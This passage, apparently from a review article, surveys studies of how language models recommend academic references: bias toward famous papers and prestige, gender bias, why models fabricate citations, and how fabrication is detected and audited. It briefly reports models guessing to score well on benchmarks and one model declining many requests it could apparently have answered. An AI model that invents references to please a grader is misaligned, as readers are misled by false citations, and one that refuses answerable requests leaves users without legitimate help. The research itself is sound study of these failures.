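Part of this difference comes from the design. The prompts left out the authors' names, so a model couldn't favour their colleagues unless it guessed who had written the paper. The low rate of self-citation in the GPT-4o experiment is better evidence, because GPT-4o had the names. The network provided distances for only about a quarter of the authors' citations and at most that share of any model's. And a short distance isn't always a sign of favouritism, since co-authors often work on the same problem.

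### Changing a paper's prestige but not its content

Famous papers may also be better, so we can't tell from a high citation count whether a model responds to a paper's fame or its content. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing the details around a paper while keeping its title and abstract the same.

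In one study, researchers wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics and gave eight models ten candidate papers for each. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, along with its authors' institutions and h-indices, and had to recommend one paper. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) In one version, the researchers swapped the venues, citation counts, institutions and h-indices of high-ranking and low-ranking papers. In another, they inflated these details for middling papers.

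Swapping the details changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and inflating them changed 21.7%. Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with prestige, because the models ran on their default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers.

Looking at which papers gained and lost is more informative. The table groups the recommendations by the papers' real standing, regardless of what details the models saw. "Emerging" papers are from 2024 to 2026.

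| Details the models saw | Top papers | Middle papers | Low papers | Emerging papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Swapped | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Inflated | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |
| For comparison, share of the candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Random variation wouldn't consistently move choices away from the top papers, so the models must have been responding to the swapped details. Content seems to have mattered too. If the models had looked only at prestige, the low-ranking papers would have become clear favourites after the swap. Instead, their share of the choices rose only to about their share of the candidates.

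Inflated details had much less influence, raising the middling papers' share by only two points. Still, 68.2% of the recommendations that changed went to a paper with a higher prestige score, compared with only 40.9% after the swap. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that swapping disturbs the whole ranking, so a model that drops its first choice could recommend almost any of the other papers.

The newer commercial models were the most consistent. The swap changed 22.4% of GPT-5.4's recommendations, 24.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 26.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's, compared with 33% to 63% for five small open models. In a pilot with only three of the small models, venue had the strongest influence and the authors' institutions had almost none. The order may be different for the commercial models.

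Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. A strongly worded instruction reduced how often their recommendations changed after a swap from 44.2% to 31.4%. It had a bigger effect on their explanations, reducing mentions of prestige from 31.6% to 7.6%. So an explanation that refers only to a paper's content is weak evidence that the model ignored the paper's prestige.

### The gender, race and country of authors

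Tian and colleagues also asked their three models to name 50 important scholars in each area, and compared the answers with a list of 50 scholars selected by citations and manual screening. The models' answers didn't include significantly more men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries than the comparison list.

Men still dominated both the models' lists and the comparison list, because the comparison list reflects who is already prominent in artificial intelligence. The result on race is uncertain, since the researchers inferred race from names and different methods often disagreed.

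*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested for gender bias by having models choose references from a list. The study took 660 papers from 22 fields and gave the works they cite invented male or female authors. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku read a paper's title and abstract and picked the ten most relevant works from 20, 30 or 48 candidates. Each candidate appeared under male names in some lists and female names in others, so differences in quality cancel out.

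The bias score is (m − f) / (m + f), where m is how often the model picked a work under male names and f is how often it did so under female names. GPT-4o scored 0.042 when the names belonged to the less common gender in the list, so it picked works about 9% more often under male names than under female names. When the names belonged to the more common gender, the advantage for male names was about 2%. The two Claude models tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the list.

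No model showed a significant gender difference when the list was half male and half female. This is odd for GPT-4o, since a simple preference for male names should also appear in an even list. Its preference may depend on the mix of names, or the effect may have been too small to detect in the even list. Adding an instruction to treat all authors neutrally did little to reduce the bias.

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Tian and colleagues asked models to recall people, so a model could match the comparison list just by repeating the field's famous names. The study by He isolated the effect of the names themselves by using invented authors, who have no fame to recall. An effect this small would also be nearly invisible in a list of 50 scholars. If 10 of the 50 would otherwise be women, a 9% advantage for men would reduce that to a little over 9.

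### Distortion or sensible caution?

A preference for famous papers can be reasonable. Other researchers have used and criticised these papers for years, and a newcomer to a field needs to know them. The existing papers that GPT-4o recommended were also more likely to be cited in patents and clinical trials than the authors' own references, which suggests that many were useful outside academic debate. Its suggestions were usually on topic, and a model that sticks to well-known papers is less likely to invent a reference.

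But fame is only a rough guide to quality, because papers attract some of their citations by already being well cited. Suppose a paper's chance of gaining the next citation is proportional to cᵃ, where c is the number it already has. If a is 1, a paper with 100 citations is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a paper with 10, and on average the ratio between their counts stays the same. If a is 1.2, it is about 16 times as likely, and the ratio tends to grow. The models' bias towards highly cited papers suggests that they choose as if a were higher than it is for human authors, so relying on their lists would concentrate citations further.

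Jinadu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of distortion, because giving a paper another paper's venue and citation count doesn't improve its content. They don't regard every use of prestige as bias, though. Someone who asks for highly cited work has good reason to want a model to consider citation counts, but the models in this study had to find the paper that best answered a question.

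Whether a list is good therefore depends on its purpose. GPT-4o's preferences would suit a student who wants an introduction to urban ecology. They would be less useful to the hedgehog researchers, who probably already know the famous works and need the obscure study that measured street lighting the same way.

How much the bias affects science also depends on how authors use the suggestions, which none of these studies tracked. Researchers could give model recommendations to a random half of a group of authors drafting papers, then compare the two halves' finished reference lists. If the recommendations mostly repeat what authors would have cited anyway, the papers cited by each half should have similar citation counts.

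## Why models recall some references and invent others

A language model writes a reference one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every token is, given the text so far, and chooses one. If a reference appeared thousands of times in the training text, the right token is nearly certain at every step, and the model reproduces the reference exactly. If it appeared only a few times, similar references have more influence on the probabilities, so the model fills in the parts it hasn't learned with names, phrases and journals that are common in the field.

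A small drop in a model's certainty about each token can make it much less likely to get a whole reference right. Suppose a reference is 30 tokens long and the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If the right token has a 99% chance at every step, the whole reference comes out right 74% of the time. If it has a 90% chance, the whole reference comes out right only 4% of the time. A wrong token also becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so one error makes others more likely.

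### A fabricated reference made from real ones

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example involving RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend. Asked for recent papers on the method, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced a nonexistent 2010 article with four listed authors. Most parts of the reference resemble real works.

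| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| First two authors | P. Chitturi and B. Raghunathan | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a paper on product preferences with a third author |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal with almost exactly this name |
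| Volume and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None |

The two titles start with the same four words. The real one then continues with the rare phrase "iso-value curves", and the invented one with the very common phrase "customer data". We would expect this if GPT-4.1 had only a weak memory of the real title. It had also written the author names before the title, and had already got those wrong.

Tracing the parts of an invented reference to real papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any title in marketing shares phrases with real ones. Matching surnames are more convincing, because two uncommon names that also appear together on a real paper, in the same order, are unlikely to be a coincidence.

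Agrawal and colleagues found similar mixtures in computer science. One model invented the title "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", which could combine a real title that ends in "for Grid Computing" with another about access control in the cloud.

Models could also have learned fabricated references from published papers, though this doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least in biomedicine, where Topaz and colleagues found that models rarely repeated fabrications already in the literature.

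### How GPT-4.1's accuracy rose with citations

To find out which papers a model can recall, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. A reference scored 2 if every detail was right, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if the paper did not exist. Of the 100 references, 15 scored 2, 68 scored 1 and 17 scored 0. References on vision transformers and diffusion models, two popular methods for working with images, scored highest. Those on graph transformers and LoRA, a way to adapt a trained model with little compute, scored lowest, though each topic had only five references.

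Niimi then split the references at the median of 818 citations. The more cited half averaged 1.245 and the less cited half 0.725. But invented papers have no citations, so they presumably went into the less cited half. If all 17 did, the real papers in that half averaged about 1.09, and most of the gap disappears.

A second analysis avoids this problem by using only real papers, 81 of them. Niimi turned each generated reference and the correct version into embeddings and calculated their cosine similarity. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line is:

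similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The predicted similarity is 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2.

Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word once a paper has about 1,000 citations. The evidence for this threshold is weak because it comes from the least cited paper among the nearly perfect references, which had 1,248 citations. Near-verbatim recall starts to appear around that level, but it isn't reliable there. GPT-4.1 got the year, venue, volume and pages wrong for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation (giving a model documents to work from), which had 12,218 citations. About half of the 100 references were to papers with more than 818 citations, but only 15 were entirely correct.

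Niimi also fitted an S-shaped curve and found its midpoint at roughly 100 citations, later revised to 90. Niimi described this as the point where a model starts to move from generating references to memorizing them. But every S-shaped curve has a midpoint, so finding one doesn't show that anything changes inside the model there.

### Which details a model recalls first

A follow-up, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, revised 2026), uses the same 100 references and checks seven details of each of the 68 that were partly right. GPT-4.1 got more details right for papers with more citations.

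| Detail | Correlation with log citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal or conference | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

Accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with citation count, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi suggests that these differences reflect how often each detail appears in the training text. A blog post may give a paper's title and first author, but page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

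Niimi's explanation for the surprising result on years is that GPT-4.1 guesses a year from when the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is that the model may have just copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi examines closely, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

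A much larger study also suggests that years aren't especially hard. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references that nine open models generated on 50 computer science topics. The models got years right about as often as titles. They got author lists right least often, less than 14% of the time when asked for 15 references at once.

Models can make errors even about famous papers, because those papers can resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 combined their authors with the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi compares this error, only as an analogy, to a Hopfield network, an early model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a false one.

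### Citation counts and training data

These studies use citation counts because developers rarely publish their training data. The idea is that a heavily cited paper appears in many reference lists, and so in many training documents. However, the two can differ for several reasons:

- Developers filter their data and remove duplicates, and many of the articles that cite a paper may be behind a paywall.
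- A paper can appear often in blogs, courses and software documentation without many formal citations.
- Databases keep counting citations after a model's knowledge cutoff.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested whether citation counts are still a reasonable substitute for how often a paper appears in training data. They searched for 6,048 papers in two large collections of text used to train open models, and counted their Google results. On average, papers with more citations appeared more often in all three. The Google counts needed some cleaning, because a paper with no citations called "Is this tragic or comic" had 49.3 million results. The test supports using citation counts to compare large groups of papers, but it can't show how often GPT-4.1 saw any particular paper.

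Zhong and colleagues then gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The error score is the number of wrong and missing names divided by the number of different names in the real and generated author lists combined. If A, B and C wrote a paper and the model answers A, B and D, two of the four names are errors, so the score is 0.5.

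For papers with at most two citations, all three models had error scores above 0.98, so they hardly ever named a correct author. For the most cited papers, the scores were 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude. Each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of an error by about a third, after allowing for its field, year, title length and number of authors. This is better evidence than Niimi's 100 references because the researchers chose the papers. When a model chooses its own references, we see only the obscure papers it happened to recall.

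The size of the model matters too. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to references from 16 open models:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Quality combines how accurate the references are with how relevant they are. For the most and least studied topics in the test, the formula predicts:

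| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The two variables account for about 60% of the variation in quality. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep separate, so they interfere with each other. A fact that appears often in training leaves a stronger trace, and a larger model has less interference. The formula fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

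The larger models also recalled less famous papers. The real references from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion. The smallest models could recall little. One with a billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references and included a "Smith" in every topic.

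### Field, age and list length in the GPT-4o experiment

In the GPT-4o experiment, existence rates were significantly higher in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, and lower for newer references. Algaba and colleagues think age partly explains the difference between fields, because the humanities and social sciences cite older works. An older work has had more time to appear in other works' reference lists, and so in the training text.

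References that GPT-4o dated to recent years were less likely to exist, but this doesn't show that it tried to recall recent papers and failed, because the year in a fabricated reference is fabricated too. Existence rates varied little with the age of the focal paper, staying between 40% and 50% throughout the period.

Age may not be the only reason fields differ. Zhong and colleagues sampled papers evenly across citation levels in eight sciences, and the models still made the most errors in chemistry and materials science and the fewest in computer science and physics. But once the researchers accounted for citations and other features of the papers, the field explained only about 2% of the remaining variation. They didn't test the humanities. Asking models about history and chemistry papers of the same age and citation count would show whether the field itself matters.

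The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the weak correlation of −0.10 between the number of references requested and the existence rate understates the effect of long lists. They asked nine models for 5, 10 and 15 references on the same topics, and the share of correct titles fell in every model as the lists got longer. It dropped from 52.7% to 34.1% for Mistral Small and from 45.8% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply. The models were fairly small, so GPT-4o might run out of real works more slowly.

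### Why a model answers when it could decline

Weak memory explains why a model gets a reference wrong, but not why it gives one instead of answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to both stages of training.

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Suppose we use the model's own probabilities to sort statements into true and false, half of them true and half random errors. Then, roughly:

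share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The full formula subtracts two terms. They are small if possible false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do with references, and if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they match how often things occur in the training text.

Some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so it has to have seen that birthday in training. For such facts, the error rate should be at least the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already derived a similar limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and they gave references to non-existent articles as an example of hallucination.

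This limit probably explains only some of the fabricated references. Most published papers appear online more than once, on the publisher's site, in databases and in other papers' reference lists. Models also get many details wrong even for papers with hundreds of citations. Limited storage, as Smith and colleagues propose, better explains those errors.

In the second stage, developers train the model further to make it more useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails to remove guessing because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability p of being right would earn 2p − 1 points on average, which is better than "I don't know" only when p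 is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty, instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example close to recommending references. Three chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

The argument about guessing is sound, but we can't use it to work out how many fabricated references come from guessing. Researchers could estimate this by training two copies of the same pretrained model and penalizing invented references in only one. The prompts in these studies also give models little opportunity to decline. Algaba and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references, Niimi let GPT-4.1 leave a field blank but still asked for five papers, and Zhong and colleagues accepted only a list of names. In all three studies, models may have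 fabricated more references than they would have if they could easily say that they didn't know.

### Asking a model about its own references

If a model could detect its own invented references, it could leave them out. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models can do this by asking them follow-up questions about references they had just produced. Each model first gave five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. Based on a web search, the researchers classified 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's as fabricated.

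They then tried two kinds of check. In the direct check, they asked the model whether the paper exists. They worded the question in three ways, asked each version ten times and recorded the share of "yes" answers.

An indirect way to check a reference is to ask the model who wrote the paper, in three separate conversations, and then have it estimate how much the lists of names overlap. Agrawal and colleagues borrowed the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. A model that remembers the paper should give the same authors each time, while one that invented it must also invent the authors and will probably give different ones.

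Each check's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real reference higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. For GPT-4, the best direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect check 0.878. The indirect check did better than every direct question for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind was effective for the smallest Llama 2 model.

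The indirect check fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real paper if the model remembers the title but not the authors. This is probably common for obscure papers, since models are so bad at recalling author lists.

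These results come from old models, but a newer experiment also suggests that models can recognize more than they can produce. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a paper's title with four complete author lists, one of them correct. Even for papers with at most two citations, where it could hardly name a single author unaided, its accuracy was 79% after correcting for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model mostly has the information but fails to retrieve it. That may overstate what the model knows, since a title can reveal its authors' country or specialty. When the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, accuracy dropped, though it remained well above chance.

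Asking a model how sure it is works much less well. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested this with questions about data protection law in Saudi Arabia and the European Union. Models reported an average confidence of 0.91 out of 1 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. Any cutoff strict enough to remove most fabrications would also remove most of the correct answers. These citations were to articles of a law, so the figures may differ for citations to papers.

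### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to an open model can also look at its hidden states, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. Zhong and colleagues recorded them at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. In Qwen3 32B, a simple statistical model using these numbers accounted for 61.5% of the variation in papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% using only the words and meaning of the title. Qwen3 made fewer errors in naming a paper's authors when the hidden states suggested that the paper was better known. So Qwen3 already had information about how well known a paper was, but it still named authors for obscure ones.

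To look for signs of errors in each detail of a reference, such as its title or authors, Chen and colleagues fed finished references back into Qwen2.5 32B and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states. The probes detected errors with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the detail. But a probe trained on one detail did little better than guessing on any other, so there may be no single signal that a reference is invented. The probes also read each detail after the model had written it, so these results don't show that the model could have detected the error in advance.

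The researchers then altered small groups of neurons associated with errors. Switching off 224 of them raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Each test used only about 100 references, so the improvement comes to six or seven titles and could be chance. Making the same neurons four times as active cut correct titles to 4.7%, a drop far too large to be chance. However, the researchers never amplified random neurons, so we can't tell whether amplifying any 224 neurons would do similar damage.

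Hidden states may also add little to the information in the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built an error detector using output information available when the model answers, then added hidden states. This improved AUC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. They tested general questions. The same comparison on references would show whether hidden states improve detection enough there to be worth using, given that most users of commercial models can't see them.

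## How fabrication varies with the model, the request and access to search

The GPT-4o experiment used one model and one prompt, so it can't show how much fabrication depends on either. The March 2026 audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* sent the same requests to ten models, running each request three times. Each request asked for at least eight papers on one of 101 topics in structural engineering, artificial intelligence, biomedicine and climate science, such as fatigue in welded steel or the effect of ocean acidification on coral reefs.

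The table shows the share of each model's references that the audit's program could not match to a real record. The strict rule requires a similarity score of 80 out of 100, and the looser rule requires 65.

| Model | References | Unmatched, strict rule | Unmatched, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
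| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% |

Nearly all the references that pass only the looser rule seem to be real, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the true fabrication rates. The models also differ much less in that column.

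The choice of rule affects what we conclude about newer models. Under the strict rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 did eight points worse than Haiku 3.5, which the audit treats as a surprising regression. Under the looser rule, the gap is less than four points. Switching from the strict rule to the looser one also moves GPT-4o-mini from 22 points behind the newer GPT-5-nano to one point ahead.

Model size had a more consistent effect. Under both rules, Llama 4 Maverick did better than the smaller Scout, and GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5-nano. Open-weight models did about as well as the others. The share of references with no match varied by field. Under the strict rule, it was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering.

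We can't compare these rates directly with GPT-4o's 57.4%, because the audit gave models only a topic, so they could name its best-known papers. A model given the hedgehog paper's abstract has to find 31 references for a much narrower question.

### Famous papers, recent papers and a puzzle in the totals

Half of the requests asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic (the audit's "seminal" wording), and half asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Under the strict rule, 55.0% of the references given in response to the seminal wording were unmatched, compared with 74.1% for the recent wording. Every model did worse on recent work, by 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) to 24 (Llama 4 Scout). We'd expect this if models recall papers better when more of their training text mentions them.

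However, these rates don't fit the table. If all the references came from these two kinds of request, the overall rate would be between 55.0% and 74.1%, but it is 41.7%.

The total probably includes references that the models didn't have to recall. In another part of the audit, models chose the five most relevant papers from a list of candidates on a topic. If the candidates were real, these choices would usually match a record and lower the overall fabrication rate.

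The number of responses supports this explanation. Of the audit's 15,150 responses, 3,030 came from a separate test without references. The two wordings, each used for 101 topics with three repeats and ten models, account for another 6,060. That leaves 6,060 responses for the candidate lists, or 606 per model, and five choices in each would make 3,030 references per model.

GPT-5-mini has only 3,555 references, so perhaps 500 of them came from memory, while Llama 4 Scout would have nearly 6,000 from memory. GPT-5-mini may therefore lead the ranking mainly because it recalled so few papers, most of which may have been unmatched. Of all the different titles the two GPT-5 models named, 54% came from both, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models. This makes sense if both were mostly choosing from the same lists.

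This estimate is rough. GPT-5-nano has 767 unmatched references, more than it could have recalled by this count, so some of its choices from the lists must also have failed to match. The data are public, so someone could settle the question by calculating each model's rate without the candidate lists. Until then, the ranking is weak evidence of which models recall references best.

The audit also concludes that models fabricate references only because users ask for them, since none of the 3,030 responses in the test without citations contained one. But the instructions for that test told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows only that they can follow this instruction. Without it, they might still cite papers unasked.

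### When several models name the same paper

Agreement between models can help to identify real references. In the audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model named had a match, compared with 87.4% of those that two models named and 95.6% of those that three or more named. Repeating the request to one model had a similar effect. Over three attempts, 28.6% of the references that appeared once had a match, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

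The idea is reasonable, because there are so many possible invented titles that two models are unlikely to produce the same one. But the candidate lists may have inflated these figures too. Models that choose from the same real papers will often agree, and the papers they choose will exist whether or not the models could have recalled them.

Keeping only the references that several models name also removes real papers that only one model recalled. These are likely to be less famous papers, so removing them could make citation bias worse.

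The audit also included a classifier trained to spot unmatched references from their text alone. Its AUC was 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on references from models left out of its training data. Unmatched references tended to list fewer authors and rarely included "et al." (5%, compared with 22% of matched ones). The classifier could help decide which references to check first, though it may partly have learned to recognize references copied from the candidate lists.

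### Larger and newer models

The audit left out the largest models. Topaz and colleagues included several of them in their September 2026 test, which covered 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026, all without access to search. Their test is also closer to the abstract-based one because the models work from a passage in a real paper.

Across all the models, 55.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, at 98.4%. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses.

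Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. Of the responses that did give one, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, had a fabrication rate of 13.0%.

For every 100 requests, Opus 4.8 would name about 38 real papers and invent 10, while Sonnet 4.5 would name at least 84 and invent 13. If Opus 4.8 can recall the literature as well as Sonnet 4.5 can, it declined many requests it could have answered. A fabrication rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of requests the model declined.

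These scores don't measure whether the papers suited the passages. Topaz and colleagues didn't check this, and 50 of the 69 passages had no genuine reference to recover because the one in the published paper was fabricated.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published results from the abstract-based test for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Mobini and colleagues obtained the newest results, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenJudge has a public leaderboard for its Reference Hallucination Arena, but that benchmark also asks for papers on a topic, five by default. We couldn't tell from a high score there how well a model could supply 31 references for a particular abstract.

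### The topic and the wording of the request

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues tested how fabrication varies within one field. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other only on digital treatments, such as apps. They asked for at least 20 references per review and searched by hand for all 176 that GPT-4o gave.

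| Disorder | Fabricated in general review | Fabricated in specialized review | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

GPT-4o invented far fewer references for depression, the best known and most studied of the three disorders, than for binge eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder. The effect of a specialized request is less clear. The fabrication rate rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but fell for body dysmorphic disorder, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

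Each cell in the table comes from a single review, so even the significant results are less certain than they look. The statistical tests treated every reference as independent, but references in the same review share a prompt and a run of the model. Generating each review ten times would show how much the rates vary by chance.

GPT-4o gave only 17 of the 20 references requested for the specialized review of body dysmorphic disorder. It may therefore have added fewer references just to reach the requested number, which could explain the fall in fabrication.

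Linardon and colleagues also found that a working DOI is poor evidence that a reference is real. Of the 33 fabricated references with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article.

Detailed instructions might reduce errors, but the evidence is limited. Kodali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas*, gave GPT-4 titles, web addresses and DOIs and asked for complete BibTeX entries. A standard prompt produced 6 accurate entries out of 13. A longer prompt, with instructions to consult only named academic databases and cross-check the title, authors and DOI, produced 10 out of 12.

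With so few entries, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The scoring is also questionable, because Kodali and colleagues compared the entries with Crossref records, yet a program that fetched its entries straight from Crossref scored 0 out of 18. GPT-4 was also given details of each work, so the experiment tested whether it could complete references, not recommend them.

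Researchers also give models different instructions about uncertainty. The audit told models to cite only papers they were confident exist. Liu and colleagues told models to give their best guess if uncertain and label it as low confidence. Asking for a best guess may produce more fabricated references, but the label lets researchers check whether the model can identify its weakest answers. Neither team tested the other's instruction, so we don't know how much the difference affects the results. Changing only this instruction, with the same models and topics, would show its effect.

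### Telling a model which references don't exist

In their machine learning experiment, Algaba and colleagues told GPT-4 which of its references had no match and asked it to replace them. The table shows the results as a share of all suggestions, averaged over five runs.

| Suggestions that | First attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Match a database record | 64.4% | 86.7% |
| Appear anywhere in the paper's reference list | 17.0% | 19.7% |
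| Appear in the introduction | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Match the exact gap (single citations only) | 13.1% | 13.4% |

Only about 12% of the real references that feedback added were on the paper's list, compared with 26% of those in the first attempt.

One reason is that the remaining gaps were harder to fill. Where GPT-4 had invented a reference, the work actually cited tended to have fewer citations than where it had named a real one. Telling the model that a title doesn't exist gives it no new information about an obscure paper it can't recall, but it can replace the title with a better-known work on the same subject.

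The existence and relevance of a model's references can improve separately. If a developer trained a model to name only papers it remembers well, its existence rate could rise while its recall stayed the same or fell. A newer model that fabricates less than its predecessor therefore doesn't necessarily know more about which works a paper should cite.

Feedback also changes what the test measures, because after the first attempt part of the existence rate comes from the database lookup rather than GPT-4's memory. A fair report would give the scores before and after feedback, along with the number of attempts.

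### Choosing from a list

Supplying candidates changes the task from recall to selection. In the audit's version, each candidate came with its title, authors, year and journal. The model had to explain each of its five choices and was not allowed to add other papers. The audit doesn't report separate results for this condition, so we can't tell how often the models chose well or added papers anyway.

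A model will score much higher when it picks references from a list than when it recalls them freely, partly because a short list makes guessing easier. If a tester mixed the hedgehog paper's 31 references with 69 other works and asked the model to pick 31, random picks would include 9.6 of the references on average, a recall of 31%. GPT-4o's recall without a list was about 3.7%.

The difficulty depends largely on the other 69 works. A model could easily reject papers on breast cancer screening, but would need much more knowledge to reject other studies of street lighting and mammals. Testers therefore need to report both how they chose the alternatives and the score expected from guessing.

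A list of candidate papers can still help test what a model knows. If the model regularly picks the right works from difficult alternatives but can't name them unaided, part of its problem is recall. The list should contain only titles, because an abstract would let the model judge a paper it had never encountered.

### What search changes

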